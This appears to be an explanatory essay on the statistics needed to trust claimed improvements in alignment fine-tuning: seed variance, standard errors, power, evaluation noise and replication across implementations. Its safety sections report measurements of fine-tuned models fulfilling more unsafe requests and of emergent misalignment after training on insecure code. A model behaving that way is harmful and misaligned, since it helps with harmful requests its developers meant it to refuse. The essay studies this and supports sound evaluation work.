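# How Many Training Runs Are Needed to Trust a Claimed Improvement in Alignment Methods

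## The question and the statistics it needs

An alignment method is a procedure for making an AI model behave as its developers intend, for instance by refusing to help with a crime. Many such methods for language models use fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples or with rewards for good answers. To test whether a new method beats an old one, researchers train a model with each, give both models the same test questions and compare their scores. But training involves random choices, so running the same method again produces a different model with a different score. Researchers therefore have to show that the gap between the two methods is larger than the gap retraining alone would produce.

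A team might report a new safety fine-tuning method after training one model with it and one with the old method. In a test, the model trained with the old method carried out 24% of the harmful requests, and the model trained with the new one carried out 18%. A second run of each method might have given 23% and 17%, or 20% and 21%. The team can't tell from the reported results which is more likely, because a single run of each method gives no information about how much results vary between runs.

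Two runs of the same training method can differ by more than six percentage points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In their most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

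The number of runs a claim needs depends on the true difference between the two methods' average scores (the effect, written δ) divided by the seed-to-seed standard deviation (σ), which is the typical distance of one run's score from its method's average. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. The number also depends on how many ideas the team tried before this one, since on average one out of twenty worthless ideas will pass the usual statistical test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured a σ of 4.4 points when they fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. They calculated that they would need about 11 runs per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, which in both cases was more than they could run.

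### What a seed controls

A computer produces its "random" numbers from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Researchers often fine-tune a model by adding an adapter, a small set of new weights that they train while the original weights stay frozen. In the runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the seed determined the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples.

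Reinforcement learning adds another source of luck. The model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely, so the course of training depends on which answers the model happens to sample. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods on questions about images. Every run began from the same model, and the seed controlled only the data order and the sampled answers. *WinDOM* (2026), which studies models that operate computer screens, isolates this source more strictly. Its three runs started from byte-identical weights, and the trained models answered the test without random sampling, so all the spread between runs came from the seed's effect on training.

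Fixing the seed hides the variation between training runs without removing its cause. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with one seed all ended with a return (the total reward a robot collects) of 18.43, while five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A developer who adopts a method will train another model, on other data, with another seed, so a claimed improvement has to hold under those conditions too.

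Using the same seed for both methods does not ensure that chance affects them equally either. The methods compute different updates from early in training, so the same random numbers soon act on different models. In the image-question comparison, the older method got the best of its three scores with seed 44, while the newer method got its worst. Three seeds are weak evidence, but they suggest that one run of each method with a shared seed may not be a fair comparison.

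### Runs that differ with the seed fixed

Even with the same seed, two training runs often produce different models. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the rounding with three-digit arithmetic, where 1230 plus 23.4 makes 1253.4, which rounds to 1250. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and for some operations it combines the partial sums in an order that changes from run to run.

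PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the documentation page of a widely used training library, warns of this. Attention is a core operation of language models, and in several of its fast versions the step that works out how to adjust the weights is non-deterministic by default. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip and an Apple one draw three different random sequences from the same seed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training answers through serving software that groups requests into batches. Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation in served answers to this grouping. The load on the server changes the batch size, which changes the order of additions, and this can change the answer even when the software always picks the likeliest next word.

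In small networks, an error in the last digit matters by the end of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points when they varied only the starting weights, and 0.22 when they left on only the low-level library's non-determinism. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources together.

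This result applies less strongly to fine-tuning, which starts from a pre-trained network. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) also found that runs diverged after a change to a single weight early in training, but pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than fresh ones. The size of that difference varied greatly between tasks, so the remaining effect of luck needs to be measured for each kind of training.

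Engineers can remove the hardware variation by using a slower serving mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs on an 8-billion-parameter model that produced identical curves in a mode about 34% slower on average. Identical runs are valuable for finding bugs, but the second run adds no information for comparing methods.

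### Seven terms, worked on ten runs

Suppose the team from the opening example now trains each method with five seeds. The invented scores below give the percentage of harmful requests that each model carried out, and the first column shows the scores behind the original claim.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 24 | 18 | 26 | 24 | 23 | 23 | 3 |
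| New | 18 | 26 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 3 |

The average is the sum of the scores divided by the number of runs. The new method still has the higher average, but its lead is only 2 points, down from 6 in the first pair of runs.

The standard deviation measures how widely single runs scatter. For the old method, the distances from the average are 1, −5, 3, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 36. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 9, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 3. More runs give a better estimate of the standard deviation but do not make it smaller, because it describes the training procedure. It also helps in judging the original claim. If the two methods were identical, with a standard deviation of 3 and scores that follow a bell curve, one run of each would still show a gap of 6 points or more, in either direction, about one time in six.

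An average over several runs varies less than a single run, and the standard error measures how much it varies. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here that is 3/√5, or about 1.34 points, for each method. Both averages are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √(1.34² + 1.34²), or about 1.9 points. The result to report is a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1.9.

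A standard error covers only variation in what the researchers repeated, such as test questions or training runs. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) works through a case in which a trained model scored 90.5% and its starting model 89.5%, each on 200 questions. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of 2.1 points and the difference between them a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 1-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. The 3.0 points still exclude variation between training runs with different seeds, which cannot be measured by adding more test questions.

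A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true difference. With five runs per method, the interval extends about 2.3 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, here from −2.4 to 6.4 points. The ten runs are therefore compatible both with a new method that is slightly worse than the old one and with the 6-point gain in the original claim.

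With very few runs, the interval is also wide because the standard deviation is only a rough estimate. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average interval with three seeds was less than half as wide as with two, and with five it was about a quarter as wide as with two. On two tasks, though, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not match them.

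The p-value is the probability that luck would produce a gap at least this large if the two methods had the same true average. For the ten runs it is 0.32, or about one in three. This is not the probability that the new method is useless, which also depends on how plausible the method was to begin with and how many others the team tried.

Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value falls below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. At this threshold, about five in 100 comparisons between identical methods will be false positives.

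A comparison can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it detects a true effect of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues' 2020 survey of language technology experiments, gives 80% as the customary minimum. With a standard deviation of 3 points and five runs per method, power is about 79% for a true 6-point improvement and about 15% for a true 2-point improvement.

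The experiments that do reach significance would also mislead. With these numbers, the measured gap must exceed about 4.4 points to be significant, so a true gain of 2 points passes the test only when it is measured at more than twice its size. Card and colleagues warn of this exaggeration, and add that significant results from weak experiments sometimes point in the wrong direction.

Small experiments can still settle a question when the effect is much larger than the noise. In the image-question comparison, three seeds per method gave an average gain of 3.15 points, with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65 and a p-value of 0.012. Three runs were enough because the gain was more than nine times the standard deviation within each method, which was about a third of a point. In the safety example, the ratio of gain to standard deviation is 2 if the claimed 6 points are real, and less than 1 if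 the true gain is closer to the 2 points estimated from five runs.

### Why alignment claims are exposed

Many claimed improvements are a few points, small enough for training noise to matter, and each extra run takes as much compute as the first. Fraser and colleagues observe that researchers usually run such safety experiments just once because of the computing cost. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, answers a checklist question about statistical significance with the sentence, "Experiments on LLMs are too expensive to run for many times."

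Some teams use a check that takes less compute than retraining. *SHARD* (2026) presents a method for making models both safe and helpful. The budget did not allow retraining every model from several seeds, so the team took trained adapters for two models and sampled each one's answers five times. Win rates moved by only a few points, which rules out a lucky sample of answers as the explanation for the results. The paper acknowledges that this check does not replace retraining.

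Some researchers who retrained their models found that their earlier conclusions did not hold. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting differences between training corpora, then reran one configuration with new seeds and had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. Verma withdrew a claim that a compressed number format did not reduce quality, because it rested on one seed. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software, inferred a limit on what its method could do from a single run with 0 successes in 14 attempts. Five runs of the same update then had success rates ranging from 0.00 to 0.86. The paper estimates that, with that much noise, a single-run gain of the size published in the field has close to a 50% chance of having the right sign.

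A mistaken gain on a mathematics benchmark wastes some effort, but a mistaken gain in safety may lead people to drop an older safeguard or release a model they would otherwise have held back. If the new method in the opening example does nothing, the model still carries out 24% of harmful requests while its developers plan for 18%. Over a million harmful requests, the model would give 60,000 more harmful answers than they expected. The opposite error also matters, because a team that tests a useful safeguard with too few runs will probably discard it.

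## Decide what the claim covers and what must be repeated

A team that reports fewer harmful answers may be making a claim about one trained model, about a training method or about an idea. These claims need different experiments, so the team has to choose one before it can work out how many runs it needs.

Suppose a company has two finished models and wants to release the safer one. It should test both on many items, with several sampled answers to each, but it has no reason to retrain either, because it only needs to compare these two models. Even if a model's low rate of harmful answers came from a lucky training run, users still benefit, because the company releases that same model.

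A developer who plans to train next year's model with the new method needs the broader claim that the method produces better models on average across training runs. The luck of the first run will not carry over, so only further training runs of both methods can support this claim.

The broadest claim is that the idea behind the method works, so that another group could write its own code from a description, make its own choices where the description leaves them open, and also get a better model. Repeated runs of the original code cannot show this because they all share that code's quirks and bugs, so the team needs several independent implementations. A paper that recommends an idea to other researchers makes this claim, even if its evidence is a single trained model.

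The table lists what can vary in a comparison and when a team has to vary it. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each learning step.

| Source of variation | What changes in a repeat | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting adapter weights, answers sampled during training | Method, idea |
| Data order | The sequence of training examples | Method, idea |
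| Training-data sample | A fresh draw of similar examples | Method or idea, if others will use their own data |
| Hyperparameter search | The settings the search arrives at | Method or idea, if others will tune it themselves |
| Implementation | The code, written again from the description | Idea |
| Base model | The model that training starts from | Method or idea, if the claim extends to other models |
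| Test items | The questions or requests in the test | All three |
| Sampled answers | The model's replies to the same item | All three |
| Grader | The person, program or model that scores the replies | All three, if the result should not depend on one grader |

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several of these sources separately on five tasks, two of which used BERT, an early language model. For most sources, the paper used 200 training runs that varied only that source. Drawing a new sample of the data changed the scores most. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation). Changing the data order or repeating the hyperparameter search had about as much effect as changing the starting weights.

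The large effect of the data draw should be interpreted carefully, because each draw changed both the training and the test examples. On the three classification tasks, the limited number of test examples was enough to explain the spread, so much of it was probably evaluation noise.

Bouthillier and colleagues also showed why a choice that stays fixed in every run limits what further runs can add. If all runs use the same hyperparameters, they share whatever luck went into finding them, so their scores are correlated. With R runs, a variance of σ² for each and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is

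σ²/R + ρσ²(R − 1)/R.

As R grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². Averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was, on the task where this worked best, about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs, in which everything varied, including the hyperparameter search. Varying everything except the search was better, matching the precision of between 2 and 100 fully independent runs, depending on the task. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for 100 fully independent runs. A team that retrains anyway can therefore improve its estimate without extra computing by changing the data order and the data sample along with the seed.

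Adding more runs does not reduce the influence of the grader or base model on the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) classifies the model, the scoring method and the temperature (a setting for how random the answers are) as fixed parts of a study's design. Their influence shrinks only if researchers repeat the study with different models, scoring methods and temperatures. A team with one base model and one grader can limit its claim to that pair, or try a second of each and report how much the result changes.

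### How precisely a test measures one model

For a claim about one trained model, the relevant statistics are those of testing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from all the items it could have contained. The variance of a model's average score is then

(V_items + V_answers/K)/n,

where n is the number of items and K the number of answers sampled for each. V_items measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and V_answers how much its answers to the same item vary.

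Only increasing n, the number of items, reduces both parts of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Sampling two answers per item instead of one then cuts the variance by a third, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The possible reduction may be smaller on real tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on a coding test, differences between problems made up 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so repeated answers could remove at most 41% of it, and for some models only 5%.

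On very small tests, chance differences in the sampled answers can still dominate the result. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on competition mathematics 20 times each, changing only the seed that controls the sampling of answers. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points on tests of 30 and 40 problems. On the 30-problem test, one extra correct answer added 3.3 points. The paper calls the 5-to-15-point figures standard deviations, but a score based on 30 independently sampled answers can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures make more sense as ranges.

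The same model's score on that test also varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least 10 evaluation runs on tests this small. When they retested published reasoning models under uniform conditions, the gains reported for several reinforcement learning methods over a 1.5-billion-parameter starting model fell within that model's own variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not retrain any models, so their 20 seeds measure only evaluation noise.

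Miller's basic error bars assume many independent items, and they are too narrow when items are few or related. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. In safety tests, the usual formula fails worst when a model carries out none of the harmful requests. With 0 out of 50, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 50 runs up to about 7%.

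Related test items provide less information than the same number of independent items. Miller adjusted for this on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error tripled. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in fixed templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. A safety test that rewords a few scenarios many times can have the same problem, so a team should count scenarios as well as prompts.

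Comparing two models on the same items makes a difference between them easier to detect, because an item that is hard for both lowers both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for a coding test of 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

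A team can thus tell two finished models apart quite precisely, but none of these calculations has a term for retraining.

### Why more test items cannot replace more runs

Suppose a team makes R training runs of a method and tests each resulting model on n fresh items. The variance of the method's average score is

σ_T²/R + σ_E²/(R × n).

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, meaning the scores they would get on a test with unlimited items, so it measures only training noise. σ_E is the standard deviation of a single item's score for one model. The number of test items, n, appears only in the second term. The seed-to-seed standard deviation σ that a team measures includes both kinds of noise, since σ² = σ_T² + σ_E²/n.

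Suppose a method's models carry out 24% of harmful requests on average, with a σ_T of 3 points. A single result is either 0 or 100%, so σ_E² is about 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.1824, or 1,824 squared percentage points.

| Runs | Items per run | Answers in total | Standard error of the method's average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
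| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.5 |

With a single run, going from 1,000 to 10,000 items lowers the standard error from 3.3 to 3.0 points. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over five runs lowers it to 1.9. For a difference between two methods with one run each, the standard error cannot fall below 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, no matter how many items the test has, so the 6-point gap in the opening example would always be less than one and a half standard errors.

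More runs cannot fully replace test items either. Most teams give every model the same test, so all runs share the luck of that choice of items. As Wang points out, repeated runs on the same questions neither reduce this noise nor reveal it. The variance of the average then becomes

σ_T²/R + V_items/n + V_answers/(R × n),

and the middle term does not shrink with the number of runs. If difficulty is spread as evenly as in Miller's example, a 200-item test leaves a standard error of at least 2 points in a method's average, however many runs the team makes. Much of this cancels in a comparison when both methods face the same items. What remains comes from items that happen to suit one method better than the other.

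*Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a paper on multilingual evaluation, recommends measuring both the noise from training, by retraining the model several times, and the noise from the choice of test items, by resampling them. Resampling takes much less compute. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a study of search in ancient texts, found the two kinds of noise similar in size. Its best model's top search result was correct 58% to 63% of the time (95% interval from resampling the test sentences), and this share had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three retrainings.

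### How much of the variation between runs is real

Part of the variation between runs can be evaluation noise. Two equally good models will get different borderline items right, so their scores on a finite test will usually differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, argues that this noise accounts for almost all the variation between runs in many standard kinds of training.

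Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15. To see whether lucky seeds produced better models, Jordan split the test pictures in half. The quarter of runs with the highest scores on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. If these models had really been better, their lead would have carried over.

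A second calculation gave the same answer. Jordan treated each test picture as a biased coin, whose bias was the share of runs that got the picture wrong. Independent tosses of these coins would make the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.145 points, while the observed figure was 0.149. Subtracting the coin-toss variance from the observed variance leaves an estimate of the real differences between models:

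σ_T² ≈ (variance of the runs' scores) − (sum of the items' variances between runs)/n².

An item's variance is zero if every run gives it the same result and largest if half the runs get it right. The exact estimate multiplies the right-hand side by n/(n − 1), which makes little difference unless the test is very small. For the image classifier, σ_T was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed standard deviation.

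If the same were true of alignment training, a single run on a large test would be enough. In the ten-run example of the previous section, the old method's scores averaged 23%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On a test of 200 requests, coin tosses alone could produce that much variation. On a test of 1,000 requests they could produce at most 1.3 points, so most of the 3 points would have to come from training. The same standard deviation can therefore mean that one experiment needs more test items and another needs more runs.

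Jordan got different results for two sizes of the language model BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.80 to 0.21 points after the subtraction. For the larger model, it fell only from 2.24 to 2.08 points, because fine-tuning was unstable and the runs produced models of very different quality.

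More recent fine-tuning results are also mixed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a competition entry, reports results that seem close to Jordan's picture. Two seeds gave the same score on 1,000 test items, although the models disagreed on 17 of them. Over twelve runs, 93.8% of the items had the same result every time. Even if the result on each of the other 62 items were an independent fair coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

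The Greek reasoning models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos do not fit the coin-toss model. They report a margin of error of ±3.4 points from their 1,000 test items. If that is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Subtracting its square from the square of their σ of 4.4 points, then taking the square root, leaves about 4 points of training noise. This estimate is rough because it rests on three runs. Their logic results suggest that the coin-toss model fails because it treats answers as independent, when one shift in a model's behaviour can change many of them at once. In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change.

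Safety scores may well behave like this, since a small change in a model's general readiness to refuse would affect its answers to many requests at once. Jordan also found larger real differences between runs when the test pictures were unlike the training pictures. For 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, σ_T was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Many alignment tests use situations that the training data did not cover, so training noise could be larger on those tests too.

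An alignment team should therefore estimate σ_T from its own runs. This needs no extra runs if the team keeps the result of every item in every run. With only a few runs, the estimate is unreliable and can be negative, so an estimate near zero from three runs is a weak reason to go back to a single run.

### When the idea itself is on trial

A claim about an idea adds another source of luck, the code. If J people or AI agents each implement the idea, and each implementation gets R training runs with n fresh test items per run, the variance of the idea's average score is

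σ_I²/J + σ_T²/(J × R) + σ_E²/(J × R × n),

where σ_I is the standard deviation between implementations. With one implementation, the first term stays at σ_I² however many runs the team adds.

This matters most for automated research pipelines, in which AI agents propose ideas, write the programs and continue with whatever scored best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a winning score comes from the idea and how much from the particular program that implements it. They had AI agents make 3,048 attempts to implement assigned ideas on 31 tasks. Each task was to sort the rows of a table into categories, such as recognising handwritten digits from numerical measurements.

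Each idea started as a card that fixed the required mechanism and left other choices open. In the main experiment, 18 of the tasks had four cards each, for ideas such as stopping training early or filtering out some of the input columns. Agents wrote five programs per card for choosing a winner and later twelve fresh ones for checking it. "Bounded" agents had a few capped calls to a language model, while "Agentic" agents had a longer session in which they could read and edit files. Ning and colleagues chose winners by their scores on one part of the data, fixed those choices, and then compared the winning and fresh programs on another part. On 12 of the 18 tasks, the five candidate programs came from an earlier round that had already scored them on that second part, but the choice of winners did not use those scores.

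They selected the card whose five programs had the highest average score and kept the best of the five. On the final data, the kept programs beat the unmodified baseline by 0.48 accuracy points (Bounded) and 0.80 points (Agentic). Fresh implementations of the same cards beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. Reusing the selected code therefore added 0.38 points for Bounded (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points for Agentic (0.05 to 1.12). In each case, more than half of the gain came from the particular program, and someone who implemented the idea again should not expect that part of the gain.

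These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. The median premium was only about 0.03 points in both settings, and removing the most influential task lowered the averages to 0.20 and 0.14. The figures also count fresh programs as losses if they crashed or didn't follow the card. When Ning and colleagues kept only the cases in which an AI judge found that the programs followed their cards, the Agentic premium was 0.33 points, but one task accounted for 97% of it, and without that task the premium was 0.01. The Bounded premium fell from 0.29 to 0.08 in the same check. The experiment shows that a selected program can make its idea look better than it is, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much better.

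The differences between programs were at least partly real, since a program that did better than others for the same card on one part of the data tended to do so on the other part too, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. The four main tests compared the ideas picked by averaging several programs per card with those picked by relying on one program or taking the best score of three, and none showed a clear difference in quality.

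### Dividing a budget between implementations and runs

Ning and colleagues also give a rule for spending a fixed budget. Let c_I be the cost of writing one implementation and c_T the cost of one training run. The most precise estimate of an idea's average score comes from giving each implementation about

R* = (σ_T/σ_I) × √(c_I/c_T)

runs, and spending the rest of the budget on further implementations. (The rule counts any evaluation noise that changes from run to run as part of σ_T.) Extra runs of the same code pay off when seeds matter more than code, or when code is expensive compared with training.

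R has to be a whole number, so a second run per implementation becomes worthwhile when c_I/c_T exceeds 2σ_I²/σ_T². In the table-sorting experiments, this threshold was about 13 for Bounded agents and 9.5 for Agentic ones, but writing and checking a program took only 2.6 and 3.7 times as long, respectively, as running it with one seed. One run per program was therefore the better choice, and the time saved should go into more programs.

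Seeds mattered little in those experiments. Between 69% and 83% of the programs, depending on the group, had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. Fine-tuned language models often vary more, so an alignment team needs to use its own numbers. If σ_T is 3 points, σ_I is 1 point, and an implementation costs as much as a training run, the rule gives three runs per implementation. If an AI agent can write the code for a tenth of the cost of a run, the rule gives one, even though seeds still cause far more variation than code. This is because each new implementation needs its own training run, so adding implementations averages out the variation from both seeds and code.

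## How much fine-tuned models differ from one run to the next

A team planning a comparison needs a value for σ before it has made many runs of its own, so it usually starts from published measurements. For fine-tuned language models, these range from less than 0.1 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, the test and the behaviour being measured. Most studies used only two to five runs, so their estimates are uncertain.

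### Early measurements on small models

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks, changing only the random seeds that set the starting weights and the data order. These two factors contributed about equally to the variation in scores, and many runs on the small datasets failed partway through training. The best runs scored well above earlier published results for BERT, so a team that tried many seeds and reported only the best run could have mistaken luck for a better method.

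Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, covered more tasks with fewer runs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The standard deviation was 0.07 points on a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, and 18.2 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. (Bui and colleagues call these figures variances, but their formula gives a standard deviation. They also divide by five where the usual estimate divides by four, so the usual estimates would be about 12% larger.)

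The standard deviation of 18.2 points probably comes from runs that failed outright. Guessing on RTE gives about 50%. Three runs at about 84% and two at about 47% would produce both this standard deviation and the five runs' average of 69.6%. In the other collection, the five runs on RTE averaged 84.0%. A team that sees a σ this large should look for failed runs and make training reliable before comparing methods.

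Bui and colleagues tested five seeds, including 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky, and found that none did best across tasks. Dodge and colleagues had earlier found some starting weights that did well on all four of their tasks. Neither result is a reason to expect that a seed that worked elsewhere will work for a team's own method.

Two runs with nearly the same score can give different answers. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the standard deviation of scores across runs was only 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was 2.8 points and two runs disagreed on an average of 21% of the items. Two models that refuse the same share of harmful requests may therefore refuse different ones. If a few requests are especially dangerous,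 the developer has to check them again after every retraining, even when the refusal rate has not changed.

The example that Bui and colleagues stress cannot be right as printed. They report an average accuracy of 90.3% on MRPC, a paraphrase test, but say that two runs were both correct on only 52.3% of the items. If each run is correct on about 90% of the items, both must be correct on at least 80% of them.

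### Safety outcomes

Fraser and colleagues studied whether harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. The widest range they found, quoted in the opening section, was from 73% to 82% of unsafe requests fulfilled. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two sets of 14,624 ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. For each combination, they used five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and tested it on 440 unsafe requests at two sampling temperatures.

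Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every combination, so this conclusion does not depend on which random seed was used. The 1-billion-parameter models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite.

The 9-point range overstates the typical variation because it is the widest among 40 groups of five models (four combinations × five saved versions × two temperatures). A σ of 2 to 3 points in every group would be enough to make the widest range about 9 points. Some of this variation would be evaluation noise. Chance, acting independently on each of the 440 requests, can produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points, and the widest range apparently comes from the higher temperature, where the models also sampled their answers at random. The study gives good reason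 to distrust a single run, but it does not show how much of the variation came from training.

A second group of safety measurements covers emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code for comparison. The trained models completed 240 sentence openings three times each, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein called a model misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly lower than its secure-code version.

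Eleven of the models had results from two seeds. Two models were misaligned with both seeds, six with neither, and three with only one. For those three, a researcher who used a single seed would have reached a different verdict depending on which seed it was.

A result that is significant with one seed but not with another is weak evidence that the trained models differed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value just missed the significance threshold with one seed (0.051) and was below 0.001 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was 1.34 points with one seed and 2.29 with the other. The p-values imply that evaluation noise alone gave each gap a standard error of about 1 point, so this noise could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.

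Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which never counted as misaligned, provides better evidence of training noise. Its insecure-code version scored 0.33 points worse than its secure-code version with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.25 for the 0.70-point difference between these results. Evaluation noise alone would produce a discrepancy this extreme in at least one of 11 models only about 5% of the time.

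Across the 11 pairs of published results, the gap between the two versions has a pooled standard deviation of about 0.5 points between seeds. The two consistently misaligned models had gaps of 1.0 to 4.4 points. That standard deviation is for the difference between two trained models and includes evaluation noise, so it should not go into a formula that uses the standard deviation of single runs.

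The same study found similar inconsistency in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, nine models became significantly less truthful with at least one seed, five of them with only one. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend ending training before misalignment appears, but the right moment also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who reused the first run's stopping point would have stopped the second too late.

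Some published intervals on misalignment rates don't measure variation between runs. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model into misalignment with three seeds and judged 2,100 answers. Of these, 27.7% were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Nadaf calculated the interval by resampling the questions, so it would be wide even if the three models behaved identically, and it can't be used to estimate σ for planning. An estimate of σ matters little for the main finding, because removing a particular pattern of internal activity throughout training cut the rate from 27.7% to zero.

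### Capability outcomes

The largest recent figure comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. With the same data and settings, three seeds gave accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between data and training recipes that they had interpreted from single runs, so they abandoned five written conclusions. They kept one finding, a 6.9-point difference between recipes, because it was based on 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

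The test covered mathematics, commonsense and logic, and most of the variation came from logic, where the scores with the three seeds were 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. If the overall accuracy is the plain average of the three subjects, mathematics and commonsense together averaged 86.2%, 85.3% and 87.6%, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

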